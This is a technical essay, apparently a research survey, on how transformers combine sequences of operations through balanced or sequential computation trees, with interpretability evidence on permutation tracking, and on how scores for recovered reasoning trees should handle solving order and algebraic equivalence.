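in which each $G_{i-1}$ is normal in $G_i$ and the quotient $G_i/G_{i-1}$ is commutative. Roughly speaking, we can build the group in stages from commutative pieces. The number of layers then depends on the number of states but not on the length of the sequence. The price is width, which can grow exponentially or faster with the number of states and also grows somewhat with the length.

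The group of permutations of five objects, $S_5$, is not solvable, and neither is its subgroup $A_5$, the 60 even permutations. Liu and colleagues prove that a transformer can't handle arbitrarily long sequences from these groups if its depth is fixed, its width grows only polynomially with the sequence length, and its numbers have only logarithmically many bits. The proof assumes that TC⁰ and NC¹ are different, which most researchers believe but nobody has proved. TC⁰ is the class of problems that counting circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve, and NC¹ contains problems that need only logarithmic depth.

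In *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) extend the limit to state-space models such as Mamba, even though these process a sequence through a running state. They also show that following chess moves is as hard as $S_5$ if each move gives only the starting and ending squares. An ordinary recurrent network can track these permutations with one layer because it updates its state once per item, following the sequential tree.

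### How much depth the balanced tree needs

These limits concern sequences of any length, so they don't prevent a model with many layers from handling $S_5$ up to some maximum length. Liu and colleagues' scan needs only ⌈log₂ T⌉ layers, but its weights depend on the sequence length, and it leaves out the residual stream. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) removes both restrictions with a looped transformer, which repeats a block of layers. Eight layers repeated ⌈log₂ n⌉ times, followed by nine more, are enough for any finite-state system given $n$ inputs.

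If each layer can have its own weights, 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers are enough. A 32-layer model could therefore handle 64 inputs, and an 80-layer model about 262,000. (Merrill and Sabharwal's introduction gives 107 and 440,000, apparently without rounding the logarithm up.) Some set of weights can handle these lengths, but training might not find it. The lengths are not upper limits.

The same approach works for finding out whether one point in a network connects to another, which resembles following a chain of if-then rules. Let $B_\ell(i,j)$ mean that a path of at most $2^\ell$ links leads from $i$ to $j$. Then

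$$B_{\ell+1}(i,j)\iff \text{there is a } k \text{ with } B_\ell(i,k)\text{ and }B_\ell(k,j)$$

Each round doubles the length of the paths covered, and Merrill and Sabharwal need two layers per round. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) also credits the logarithmic-depth result to Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky's 2024 work on transformers and parallel computation. On a long chain of rules, a model that used this doubling method would join the rules together before applying them to the starting fact. However, Merrill and Sabharwal's construction needs $n^3$ extra blank tokens for a network of $n$ points, so it isn't a realistic picture of how a language model reads a proof.

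Merrill and Sabharwal also trained ordinary, non-looped transformers on $A_5$, using 100 million sequences of up to 1,024 permutations. For each depth from 6 to 24 layers, they recorded the greatest length $n$ at which the best training run still reached 95% accuracy. The results closely fit

$$d=4.8\log_2 n-15.8$$

where $d$ is the number of layers. Doubling the length therefore costs about five extra layers. According to this formula, 6 layers reach about 23 permutations and 24 layers about 313. Four times as many layers thus handle almost 14 times as many permutations, which is hard to square with a method that processes a fixed number of items per layer. Width helped much less, since doubling it in a 6-layer model added only about seven permutations.

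This is good evidence that trained transformers exploit associativity, but it doesn't show which tree they use. The fit is based only on accuracy, and many trees have logarithmic depth without being perfectly balanced.

Liu and colleagues had earlier trained models with up to 16 layers on 19 systems, using sequences of 100 inputs. On every system, including $S_5$, the best of 20 runs exceeded 99% accuracy. They don't claim that the models learned the scan, although in a task about moving along a line with walls at both ends, some attention heads matched a shortcut they had designed. Models that had learned to tell odd from even counts did worse on counts that were rare in training, and accuracy dropped sharply on longer sequences.

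A transformer that writes out its intermediate states has less need for a shallow tree, because it runs all its layers again for every new token. Liu and colleagues trained transformers to write these states, with attention biased towards recent tokens, and the models learned a left-to-right solution that also worked on longer sequences. A model might therefore follow a sequential tree when it writes its reasoning and a balanced one when it has to answer immediately.

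### Four algorithms for tracking permutations

In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) looked inside trained models to find out which method they use. They generated a million sequences of 100 permutations, for both $S_3$ and $S_5$, and trained models to give the arrangement after every permutation. Most of the experiments start from Pythia-160M, a 12-layer language model already trained on ordinary text.

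They considered four algorithms. The sequential algorithm applies one more permutation in each layer. The parallel algorithm finds the answer in a fixed number of layers, like the two counts for $S_3$. The associative algorithm is the scan. The parity-associative algorithm first finds the answer's parity, which is whether the permutation takes an even or odd number of swaps, and then uses a scan to find the rest.

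Li and colleagues derived the result each algorithm should give in two kinds of experiment. One was prefix patching, a form of interchange intervention. They corrupted a sequence by changing its first permutation, then replaced the internal states at one layer, for all positions up to some point, with those from the original run. To measure how far this restores the original answer, they used

$$NLD=\frac{LD_{\text{patched}}-LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{original}}-LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

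where $LD$ is the log probability of the original answer minus that of the corrupted answer. A value of 1 means the patch restores the answer completely, and 0 means it has no effect.

In the eight-item scan, patching position 1 is enough before the first layer. After layer 1, the last position will draw on the block 1–2, so the patch has to reach position 2. It has to reach position 4 after layer 2 and position 8 after layer 3. The required length doubles with each layer, whereas in the sequential algorithm it would grow by one position per layer.

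In the other experiment, they trained linear probes on the model's internal state at each layer to predict the current arrangement or only its parity (even or odd).

| Algorithm | How far the patch must reach | Share of arrangements a probe can predict after layer $l$ | Parity probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | One position further per layer | $l/T$ | Improves with the arrangement probe or stays flat |
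| Parallel | Only the changed item, then the whole sequence after a fixed layer | All, after a fixed number of layers | Perfect after a fixed number of layers |
| Associative | Twice as far per layer | $2^l/T$ | Improves with the arrangement probe or stays flat |
| Parity-associative | Twice as far per layer if both answers have the same parity, otherwise the whole sequence once the model has computed parity | $2^l/T$ | Perfect after a fixed number of layers |

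For 100 permutations, a probe after layer 4 should therefore succeed on 4% of positions if the model is sequential and on 16% if it uses the scan.

### The patterns in the trained models

In each model, patching and probing both gave the pattern of the same algorithm, either the associative or the parity-associative one. Li and colleagues found no evidence of the sequential or the fully parallel algorithm.

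The absence of the sequential algorithm isn't surprising, because a 12-layer model that adds one permutation per layer could get only about the first dozen of the 100 arrangements right. The absence of the parallel algorithm is more informative, because a fixed number of layers is enough for $S_3$. The models learned a scan even though a shallower solution exists, so what a transformer can compute in theory is a poor guide to what it will learn.

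Attention patterns in one model of the associative type gave further evidence. Li and colleagues traced connections back from the last position on three example sequences, keeping only attention weights above 0.95 that were also among the strongest at both ends. These connections formed a tree-like pattern, with wider gaps between connected positions in later layers, as in the scan. The pattern also had redundant and crossing connections, which the researchers suspect come from several overlapping trees. This is plausible because the model had to give an answer at every position, and in the scan even neighbouring positions can need completely different trees.

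In the parity-associative models, some early attention heads focused on odd permutations. The most selective head for $S_3$ put significantly more attention on odd permutations than on even ones at 90% of the sequence lengths tested, compared with about 3% for the most selective head in an associative model. At around layer 2, a probe on a parity-associative model gave the right arrangement a probability of about one third. We'd expect this if the model had computed only the parity by that layer, since $S_3$ has three even and three odd permutations.

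These models get the parity from a flat count over the whole sequence and the rest of the answer from something like a balanced tree, so no single tree describes them well. A scorer that compares only the grouping of the permutations would miss the count, even though patching shows that the answer depends on it.

The difference also affects accuracy. Both types worked up to about the length of the training sequences and then failed abruptly, but the associative models usually handled longer sequences than the other type. The parity-associative models still got the parity right after they began to get the arrangement wrong.

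### Why a model learns one algorithm or the other

Li and colleagues trained GPT-2 and Pythia models of several sizes, with and without pretraining on text, using up to 12 different orderings of the training data. Size had little effect on which algorithm the models learned. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two algorithms, whether or not they were pretrained. Pythia models tended to learn the associative algorithm if they were pretrained and the parity-associative one if they weren't. Sometimes the order of the training data alone determined which algorithm a model learned.

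Earlier training could also influence which algorithm a model learned. Models that first learned to predict the parity then learned the parity-associative algorithm. Models trained from scratch always learned the associative algorithm if they were first trained to predict the next token in artificial documents whose topics made some permutations more common than others. Training first on random documents had no such effect. Starting with short sequences and moving on to longer ones made no obvious difference.

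Two models with the same architecture and the same accuracy on the training lengths can therefore have different internal structures. A structural score from one trained model may be weak evidence about another, even if they differ only in the order of their training data.

### What the patterns leave open

Li and colleagues warn that their predicted patterns are "necessary, but not sufficient" evidence for each algorithm. A model that uses the scan should show the doubling pattern, but one using a different algorithm may show it too.

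The patching experiment gives only indirect evidence for recovering a tree, because it measures how far information about the first permutation has travelled, not whether a position holds the combined effect of a particular block. The probes looked for the cumulative arrangement from the start and its parity, but not for later blocks such as 5–6, which the balanced tree produces and the sequential tree doesn't.

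A more direct test would replace permutations 5 and 6 with another pair that has the same combined effect. If position 6 passes on only this combined effect after some layer, swapping its state between the two runs should leave the answer unchanged. Swapping in the state from a pair with a different combined effect should change the answer predictably. Lin and colleagues used a similar control when they changed the numbers in a calculation but kept the partial result fixed.

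### Flat, sequential and balanced networks

Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Group Composition*, compare how three simpler kinds of network can combine a sequence of $k$ elements of a group. A two-layer network has to combine everything at once. For addition modulo $n$, they give the required number of hidden neurons as

$$H\ge (k+1)\,2^{k-1}\lfloor n/2\rfloor$$

Adding 8 numbers modulo 10 would take 5,760 neurons, and adding 16 would take about 2.8 million. Results from 2,205 training runs with up to 21 group sizes and widths roughly follow this formula, although somewhat narrower networks often found good approximate solutions.

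The other two networks avoid the exponential growth by using associativity. A recurrent network can combine the elements from left to right in $k$ steps, with a width that doesn't depend on $k$. A deep feedforward network can combine neighbouring pairs in $\log_2 k$ layers, which forms a balanced tree. The tree for the same task can therefore be flat, sequential or balanced depending on the network, so a benchmark that accepts only one of these trees is partly measuring the network's architecture.

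Marchetti and colleagues constructed the weights of the recurrent and deep networks by hand. They didn't prove that training finds these solutions, though trained recurrent networks developed some of the predicted structure.

Training may well be the harder part for transformers. In *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026) rewrote permutation tasks as program traces in which print commands occasionally reveal the state. Transformers still failed, while suitable recurrent networks succeeded. Perhaps the feedback was too sparse. Liu and colleagues had also found that transformers struggled on $S_5$ when the training data revealed few of the states. Li and colleagues gave their models the right answer at every position, which language models rarely get from ordinary text.

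### Evidence from pretrained language models

The clearest test on ordinary language models points to neither a sequential nor a balanced tree. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested CodeLlama-13B, Llama-3.1-70B and Gemma-2-2B on short texts about seven boxes. Each text describes what is in each box, then describes objects being added, removed or moved, and ends with a question about what one box contains.

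If a model updated all the boxes as it read, a probe should find the location of every object at the end of the text. In CodeLlama-13B, such probes were right less than 30% of the time for objects mentioned in the text. Probes that only predicted whether an object was in the box in question were right nearly 90% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. The model seems to collect the relevant information only after it reads which box the question is about.

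Tang and colleagues conclude that the model gathers the changes to the queried box in parallel at the last token. If it worked through them one at a time in successive layers, the box's earlier contents should be easiest to read in earlier layers and its final contents in later ones, but they found no such order. For removals, the model uses a signal that makes the removed object less likely as an answer, whichever box the question is about. They predicted the errors this shortcut would cause and then confirmed them.

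They suspect that the task explains the difference from Li and colleagues' results. The box texts contain the answer as a word and name the object that each change affects, so a model can often find the answer by picking out the right words, without combining any changes. This doesn't work for permutations, because every move can affect where all the objects end up. The model's tree for the box task might therefore be nearly flat, in which case a reference tree with one level per change would describe the story rather than the model's calculation.

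There is even less evidence about looped language models. Merrill and Sabharwal proved their result for looped transformers, but the models they trained weren't looped. Merin tested a looped language model, Ouro-1.4B, but only on problems with two operations, where sequential and balanced trees have the same depth.

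## Independent subgoals: solving parts in any order

A balanced tree for adding eight numbers begins with four separate additions. A parallel scan does all four in one layer, but a model that writes out its steps has to write them in some order. Any order works, because none of the four additions depends on another's result.

Step u comes before step v in the dependency order if v uses u's result, either directly or through other steps. In a tree, this means that u lies somewhere below v. Two steps are independent if neither comes before the other, and two subgoals are independent if every step in one is independent of every step in the other. The dependency order is a partial order that leaves independent steps unranked. A solving order ranks all the steps, and it is valid if each step comes after all the steps it needs. The problem about Carmen's puzzles, for example, has two valid orders.

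### Counting the solving orders

For a tree with $n$ steps, the number of valid solving orders is

$$\frac{n!}{\prod_v h_v}$$

where the hook length $h_v$ counts step $v$ and all the steps below it. Hivert and Reiner (2011), in *A multivariate "inv" hook formula for forests*, credit this formula to Knuth. The balanced tree for eight numbers has seven steps. The last addition has a hook length of 7, the two below it have 3 each, and the four at the bottom have 1 each. The number of orders is therefore 5,040/(7 × 3 × 3), or 80.

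We can see why the formula works by shuffling the seven steps at random. The order is valid if every step comes after all the steps below it. *A refinement of Cayley's formula for trees* explains that this happens for step $v$ with probability $1/h_v$, because $v$ and the steps below it make up $h_v$ steps, each equally likely to come last. In a tree, these events are independent, so we can multiply their probabilities.

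The number of valid orders depends greatly on the shape of the tree. The sequential tree for eight numbers has only one valid order, while the balanced tree for 16 numbers has nearly 22 million.

Most of these orders switch back and forth between subgoals. If a model always finishes one side of the tree before starting the other, it has two choices at each of the three upper additions in the eight-number tree, which gives only 8 of the 80 orders.

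### How solving order gets into a score

All 80 orders belong to the same tree, so the order affects a score only if a study records when each step happens.

The simplest such form is a list. Suppose the benchmark lists the left half of the eight-number tree first, and the model starts with the right half. Turning one list into the other takes six edits, three to delete steps and three to reinsert them. If each edit removes a seventh of the marks, a correct calculation scores 14%.

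Using layer numbers as heights can also penalize a harmless delay. In ((a+b)+c)+(d+e), a model could compute d+e in the same layer as a+b or one layer later without delaying the answer. A safer method would check only whether each result appears before the steps that use it. This tree has three such dependencies, and either timing for d+e satisfies all of them.

### Choosing the next subgoal in logic programming

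Logic programming has an exact theorem about the order in which subgoals are solved. A logic program consists of facts and if-then rules, and a query is a list of subgoals to prove. At each step, the system picks a subgoal and looks for a fact or rule whose conclusion matches it. A matching fact removes the subgoal from the list, and a matching rule replaces it with the rule's conditions. The query succeeds when the list is empty.

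The computation rule is the policy for picking the next subgoal. According to the theorem, if a query can succeed under one computation rule, it can succeed under any other, with the same answer apart from the names of variables. The theorem's proof uses a switching lemma, by which two consecutive steps can change places if the first didn't create the subgoal that the second works on. Repeated switches can turn one valid order into another. Even when a proof of the query exists, a poor search strategy may never find it.

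The theorem also covers subgoals that share a variable, even though they aren't independent in the sense defined above. Suppose a query asks for someone who is both cold and kind. The system may find Erin by solving "cold" first and then check whether she is kind, or it may do this in the opposite order. The finished proof has the same two branches either way, with no link between them, so it doesn't show which branch found the name and which only checked it.

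Sometimes a subgoal can't start until another has supplied a value for its variable. *Properties of Input-Consuming Derivations* explains that the switching lemma then fails, although a weaker version still allows some switches that restore left-to-right order. Most arithmetic problems have this kind of dependency, because a model can't multiply a number it hasn't computed yet.

### Exchanging rules in a formal proof

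Logicians face a similar problem in the sequent calculus, a formal system in which each line states what follows from a list of assumptions. For example, "A, B ⊢ A" means that A follows from A and B. One rule joins the two assumptions into "A and B", and another weakens the conclusion to "A or C". Applying both rules in either order gives "A and B ⊢ A or C".

The two derivations have different middle lines, so a line-by-line scorer would find a difference. But the rules act on different parts of the line, and neither depends on the other, even though the notation puts the two steps in sequence.

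*Disjunction and modular goal-directed proof search* traces the study of such exchanges to Kleene's work in 1951. They matter for the identity of proofs, the question of when two derivations express the same argument. *A New Conjecture about Identity of Proofs* (Pistone, 2021) describes one approach, which assigns a graph to each derivation and counts two derivations as the same if their graphs match. Proof nets, for example, leave out the order of rules that can be swapped freely.

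But Pistone warns that such systems don't always capture every pair of proofs that intuitively mean the same thing. Some systems that do are so complex that nobody can check a proof in polynomial time. Graph criteria can also disagree with criteria based on normal forms. Logicians have solved the problem for some formal systems, but have no single definition that works for all reasoning.

Sorting rules into interchangeable groups is also a risky way to define the equivalence class. *Towards the Automated Generation of Focused Proof Systems* (2015) finds that such groups can overlap, so a rule may be exchangeable with two others that aren't exchangeable with each other. We can avoid this by defining equivalence between whole proofs instead, counting two proofs as equivalent if a series of permitted exchanges turns one into the other.

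### Shared results and unnecessary subgoals

Many arguments use the same result more than once. Suppose x = 2 + 3 and the answer is (x × 4) + (x − 1). A tree has to include 2 + 3 twice, which gives five steps and six valid orders. If the model computes x once and uses it in both branches, the structure is a graph with four steps. Only two orders are valid, because x comes first, the final addition comes last, and the two steps in between can be done in either order.

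The hook length formula doesn't work for this graph. Counting each step together with the steps it needs gives 24/(4 × 2 × 2), or 1.5 orders. *Hook inequalities* (2019) explains that counting the valid orders of an arbitrary partial order is #P-complete, so there is probably no simple formula. Checking whether a given order is valid is still easy.

A scorer needs a rule for results shared between branches, or it may penalize a model for not repeating a calculation. An interchange intervention could show whether the model computes a shared result x once or separately for each branch. If it computes x once, replacing that value should change both branches. If it computes x separately, replacing one copy should change only one branch.

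Solving one subgoal can also make another unnecessary. To prove that Erin is cold or kind, a model needs to prove only one of the two. Starting with "cold" may produce a different tree from starting with "kind", although neither branch uses the other's result. Similarly, a model that computes the first bracket in (7 − 7) × (a + b) can skip the second. Replacing the value of a + b wouldn't change the answer whether or not the model had computed it, so researchers should avoid such inputs when they test whether a model computes a + b.

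### Proof Blocks

Proof Blocks, a grading tool for university mathematics, accepts every valid order of a proof's lines and can still give partial credit. Students build a proof by arranging lines that the instructor has written. The instructor also specifies which lines depend on which others, and may add distractors, lines that don't belong in the proof. Any order that satisfies the dependencies gets full marks.

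Poulsen, Kulkarni and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Feedback and Partial Credit Grading for Proof Blocks Problems*, base the partial credit on the number of edits needed to reach the nearest valid order:

$$\text{score}=100\times\frac{\max(0,\,|V|-d^*)}{|V|}$$

Here $|V|$ is the number of lines in a correct proof and $d^*$ is the smallest number of edits. Each edit inserts or deletes one line, so moving a line takes two edits.

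The obvious way to find $d^*$ is to list every valid order and compare the student's answer with each. Poulsen and colleagues avoid this with an algorithm that works on the mistakes:

1. Find every pair of lines that the student put in the wrong order according to the dependencies.
2. Find the smallest set of lines that includes at least one from each of these pairs. This is known as a minimum vertex cover.
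3. Delete these lines and any distractors.
4. Insert the missing lines where they belong.

At least one line in each wrongly ordered pair has to move, so no method can delete fewer lines. The remaining lines no longer conflict with the dependencies, so the algorithm can complete the proof without moving them.

In one example, a correct proof has lines 1 to 6, and line 7 is a distractor. A student submits 1, 3, 4, 5, 2, 7. Line 2 should come before lines 3, 4 and 5, so three pairs are in the wrong order, and moving line 2 fixes all three. The algorithm deletes lines 2 and 7, then inserts lines 2 and 6, for a total of four edits and a score of 33%. The order 1, 2, 4, 3, 5, 6 is also valid for this proof and gets 100%. If the scorer accepted only the order from 1 to 6, this correct answer would get 67%.

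Poulsen and colleagues tested the algorithm on 7,427 submissions to 42 problems from courses at two universities. One problem had 33,264 valid orders, the most of any in the set. Listing them all took about 1.7 seconds per submission, while the new algorithm took about 5 milliseconds. Its worst-case running time still grows exponentially with the length of the submission, but this hardly matters for proofs of 10 to 20 lines.

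The tests measured speed, not whether the partial credit was fair. Leaving out one line of a six-line proof counts as one edit and scores 83%, while putting that line in the wrong place counts as two edits and scores 67%. It's debatable whether a student who misplaces the line understands less than one who leaves it out.

This method is harder to apply to language models. Students receive the lines in advance, so they can't regroup the steps if the new partial results aren't among those lines, but a model can. The method therefore handles solving order but not associativity.

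### Trees and graphs in STACK

STACK, an online assessment system for mathematics, lets graders choose between trees and graphs. STACK's *Assessing Parson's problems and proofs* explains that a teacher can write a proof as a tree of nested blocks, from which the software generates the alternative orders. The software then finds the order closest to the student's answer by counting insertions, deletions, replacements and swaps of neighbouring lines.

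This is convenient, but students can't mix lines from separate blocks. STACK's documentation gives a six-step proof in which step 5 depends on step 3, while step 4 is independent of both and can come before, between or after them. If the teacher puts steps 3 and 5 in one block, the tree method accepts 4, 3, 5 and 3, 5, 4 but treats 3, 4, 5 as one swap away from a correct proof. In the eight-number sum, the same restriction would leave only 8 of the 80 valid orders.

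For such cases, teachers can enter a dependency graph instead. STACK then lists missing steps, extra steps and pairs in the wrong order, but doesn't calculate a distance. This is more work for the teacher, but a dependency graph is the better basis for scoring reasoning trees, because a language model won't necessarily keep each block together.

### Subpaths in a small transformer

A transformer can also work on several subgoals in the same layers, so that they have no solving order. Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, found an example in the path-finding model mentioned earlier, which has six layers and 1.2 million parameters. The prompt lists the links of a 16-node tree, followed by a goal and the root, and the model has to write the path from the root to the goal. It got 99.7% of 15,000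 new trees right.

The first layer prepares the links, which leaves five layers for climbing up from the goal. For longer paths, the model also climbs from other nodes at the same time. It stores the results at positions whose tokens it no longer needs, such as commas. Brinkmann and colleagues call these register tokens. For example, the last position might hold the subpath B → C → G while a register token holds A → E → B. Joining them at B gives the path from A to the goal G.

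These climbs are independent subgoals because the model can find the nodes above B without knowing that the goal lies below it. A chain that put one climb before the other would record an order that doesn't exist.

Brinkmann and colleagues used a linear probe to read the subpaths from the register tokens after layer 4, with an F1 of 93%. They then replaced these tokens' states with states from other trees. The swap had no effect on paths of up to four steps, very little on paths of five, and a significant effect on longer ones. This is strong evidence that the model uses the stored subpaths when it can't climb far enough from the goal alone. The model also uses a simpler heuristic on long paths, favouring child nodes that aren't dead ends.

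The detailed analysis covers only prompts that list the links from the leaves up to the root. Preliminary checks suggested that the model uses different register tokens when the links are listed in another order, so a probe trained at fixed positions might miss the same subpaths in those prompts.

The survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes the early layers as computing several subpaths that may later prove relevant. Presumably some do not, in which case a graph of everything the model computes would have branches that the reference lacks, even when the answer is correct. A fair scorer would include only the subpaths that affect the answer.

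When a model writes out its steps, it must complete some parts of the same task in a fixed order. Yang, Huang and colleagues prove in *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) that a one-layer transformer can learn to write the path from the goal to the root and then reverse it. It can't start with the forward path, because a node may have several children and only the backward path shows which one leads to the goal. A scorer should therefore not treat these two stages as interchangeable.

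### Changing the order without changing the model

Masked diffusion models allow a more direct test of whether solving order matters. They start with a blank answer and can fill in its positions in any order, so researchers can compare orders on the same trained model. Usually, the model first fills in the position it is most confident about. *The Confidence Shortcut* (Kim and No, 2026) compares this order with orders based on how each task is solved.

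One of their tasks was ListOps, which consists of nested operations on single digits. In SUMMOD(MAX(MIN(2, 5), 7), MIN(3, 8)), the two MIN steps give 2 and 3, the MAX step gives 7, and SUMMOD adds 7 and 3 and keeps the last digit, 0. The model had to give the result of every operation. In the task-based order, it filled in the innermost operations first and then worked outwards.

| Task | Task-based order | Accuracy in this order | Accuracy with the most confident position first |
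|---|---|---|---|
| ListOps, 5 levels | Innermost operations first | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| ListOps, 6 levels (not in training) | Innermost operations first | 33.0% | 33.0% |
| 32-digit addition, carries through at least 28 columns | Units digit first | 100% | 99.2% |
| Mazes with a corridor of at least 30 cells | Dead ends first | 95.0% | 98.8% |
| Mazes with a corridor of at least 60 cells | Dead ends first | 100% | 93.0% |
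| Countdown number puzzles | One equation at a time | 49.7% | 53.0% |

These results are for models trained with ordinary random masking. Kim and No also tried two training methods that put more emphasis on confident predictions. On five-level ListOps problems, working outwards raised accuracy from 46.6% to 47.8% with one method but lowered it from 83.0% to 78.2% with the other.

The ListOps result suggests that the order in which a model fills in the results may not matter much. But the experiment doesn't compare two valid solving orders, because the confidence order can fill in an operation before the ones nested inside it. The model also sees the whole expression at every step, so it may compute an inner result before writing it down.

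Order mattered more in addition when a carry had to travel a long way. A column's outgoing carry depends on its incoming carry only when the column's digits add up to exactly 9. With a lower total the column never passes on a carry, and with a higher total it always does. Whether two parts of a sum are independent therefore depends on the numbers. LLaDA-8B, a much larger pretrained diffusion model, solved all 200 sums with a 28-column carry chain when it started with the units digit, but only 91.5% when it started with the position it was most confident about. Most of its errors included a wrong digit just above the chain.

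In the maze results, the task-based order helped with the longest corridors but hurt accuracy on somewhat shorter ones. A logically natural order is therefore not always best for a model.

In Countdown, the model has to reach a target number from four given numbers, and many puzzles have several solutions. To reach 96 from 86, 28, 13 and 31, it can compute 86 + 28 = 114 and 31 − 13 = 18 in either order, then subtract 18 from 114. Kim and No's checker accepts any valid solution. For each equation, it removes the two numbers used from the pool of available numbers, checks the arithmetic and adds the result to the pool. Requiring an exact match with the recorded solution gave similar overall results in their experiment.

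## Which trees should count as the same procedure

Kim and No's checker accepts any valid solution to a Countdown puzzle, because the puzzle asks only for a way to reach the target. A study that recovers a reasoning tree asks how the model got its answer, so it needs a narrower rule. The argument for scoring by equivalence class goes like this:

1. A structural score should measure whether the model follows a correct procedure.
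2. If a law of the task's operations turns one tree into another, the two trees are the same procedure.
3. Therefore, the two trees should get the same score.

The first premise is ambiguous. If any correct procedure deserves full marks, the second premise is unnecessary. For 2 + 3 + 4, adding 3 and 4 first is correct whether or not it's the same procedure as adding 2 and 3 first. But on that reading, every other reliable way of getting the right total also deserves full marks, however little it resembles the reference. The second premise matters only if the score is supposed to measure whether the model follows the reference procedure.

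On that reading, the second premise holds for swaps, which leave every partial result unchanged. It is debatable for regrouping, which replaces the partial result 5 with 7. We could say that both trees follow one procedure, "add the three numbers", and treat the starting point as a detail, or we could count two procedures because an interchange intervention can distinguish them. Both descriptions are accurate and differ only in how much detail they include.

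The premise must also cover only laws that hold for every value that can come up in the task. Regrouping fails this test in a system that caps its results at 127.

### From identical trees to identical answers

We can order the candidate relations from finest to coarsest, so that each one accepts every tree the finer ones accept. The table shows how the class of accepted trees grows for two reference trees. Distributivity is the law a × (b+c) = (a×b) + (a×c).

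| Two trees count as the same if… | Class of a × (b+c) | Class of ((a+b)+c)+d |
|---|---|---|
| they are identical | 1 | 1 |
| swaps connect them | 4 | 8 |
| swaps and regrouping connect them | 4 | 120 |
| swaps, regrouping and distributivity connect them | 12 | 120 |
| they compute the same function | infinitely many | infinitely many |

For the four-term sum, a match that allows swaps and regrouping shows that the model combined the right numbers with the right operation, but not which numbers it combined first.

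A scorer could also add laws such as x + 0 = x, x × 1 = x and x + (−x) = 0. Together with swaps, regrouping and distributivity, these are complete for integer arithmetic with addition, subtraction and multiplication, meaning that they can turn one expression into another whenever the two agree for all integers. This works because multiplying out the brackets and collecting equal terms gives the same polynomial for both. Došen's *Identity of Proofs Based on Normalization and Generality* mentions a similar result for multiplication, powers and the number 1, where a finite list of laws yields every true equation. Adding reasonable laws to a scorer can therefore produce the coarsest relation unintentionally.

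At that point, the structural score measures the same thing as answer accuracy. Suppose the recovered tree $T$ describes the model correctly, so that evaluating it on an input $x$ gives the model's answer, $f_T(x)$. If $f$ is the correct function, $T$ is in the reference tree's class exactly when

$$f_T(x)=f(x)\quad\text{for every input }x$$

If a scorer treats two trees as the same whenever they give the same value on a single problem with the numbers filled in, it checks only whether the value at the root is the right answer. The average score over a test set is then the model's accuracy, which researchers can measure without recovering any trees. A model that has memorised an answer would also pass, with a single-leaf tree. The structural score could differ from accuracy only when the recovery method got the tree wrong.

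Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, uses a relation of this kind. *How Far Apart Are Two Proofs?* (Nikolaou, 2026) used Lean to compare 70 pairs of proofs, each pair proving the same theorem, and Lean treated the two proofs in every pair as equal. That suits Lean, which only has to check that a theorem has a proof, but a structural score is meant to measure how such proofs differ.

### Multiplying out a bracket

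Someone buys 4 boxes, each containing 6 red pens and 5 blue ones. One model computes 4 × (6+5) = 4 × 11 = 44. Another computes (4×6) + (4×5) = 24 + 20 = 44. The first uses two operations and the second uses three, and the only result they share is the total. If each edit counts as one, the two trees are five edits apart.

Distributivity holds for all numbers, as commutativity does, but that isn't enough to make the trees count as the same, because the models carry out different steps. Changing the 11 to 12 inside the first model should change its answer to 48, while the second model has no 11 to change. They may also fail on different problems, since the first must multiply by the larger number and the second must keep two products in memory.

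Distributivity can make a tree much longer. A product of ten brackets, each the sum of two numbers, takes 19 operations, but multiplied out it is a sum of 1,024 products and takes 10,239. Swaps and regrouping never change a tree's leaves or how many operations of each kind it contains, which is a principled reason to count trees as the same under those changes but not under distributivity.

### Adding the numbers from 1 to 100

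A well-known shortcut for this sum pairs the numbers from the two ends. Each pair, such as 1 + 100 or 2 + 99, adds up to 101, so the 50 pairs total 50 × 101, or 5,050. The shortcut differs from adding left to right in two ways.

The first is the pairing. A model could add the 50 pairs and then add up the 50 results. This takes 99 additions, as many as working from left to right, and swapping and regrouping terms turns one tree into the other.

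The second is the multiplication, which is valid only because every pair in this list has the same total. No law of addition guarantees that for other lists. If we change the 37 in the list to 38, both ways of adding all the numbers give 5,051, but 50 × (1+100) still gives 5,050 because its tree doesn't contain the numbers from 2 to 99.

Whether the shortcut computes the same function as the full sum depends on which problems are allowed. The formula n × (n+1)/2 is always right if every problem asks for the sum from 1 to some number n, but not if a problem can contain any hundred numbers. So even the coarsest relation requires deciding which problems to include. The number-chaining shortcut that Lin and colleagues found also works only on the part of its task where no variable follows a minus sign.

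A similar question arises in the theory of algorithms. *Interactive Small-Step Algorithms I* (2007) counts two algorithms as equivalent if they behave the same way in all possible situations. These could be the situations that both algorithms can reach or those that at least one can reach, and the paper proves that both choices give the same equivalence relation. Reasoning benchmarks have no guarantee that different choices will agree, as the sum shows.

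Nikolaou used the general form of this sum to test measures of similarity between proofs. He judged the pairing argument similar to a proof by induction, which builds up the total one number at a time. He judged a third proof, based on a general formula with Bernoulli numbers, dissimilar to the induction proof.

One of his measures compares which parts of Lean's mathematical library the proofs use. When it counted only what each proof uses directly, the pairing argument scored 0.68 for similarity to the induction proof and the Bernoulli proof scored 0.85. When it counted everything the proofs depend on, the scores were 0.84 and 0.80, so this technical choice reversed the ranking. His labels are also his own judgement, and he hasn't yet checked them against other mathematicians' ratings.

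### Doubts about a single relation for algorithms

Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008) argue in *When are two algorithms the same?* that no precise equivalence relation captures what people mean when they say two programs use the same algorithm.

Their main example is Euclid's algorithm for finding the largest number that divides two numbers. The usual version takes remainders. For 21 and 6, dividing 21 by 6 leaves 3, and 3 divides 6 exactly, so the answer is 3. Another version, closer to what Euclid wrote, repeatedly subtracts the smaller number from the larger. It reduces 21 to 15, 9 and 3, then reduces 6 to 3, and stops because the numbers are equal.

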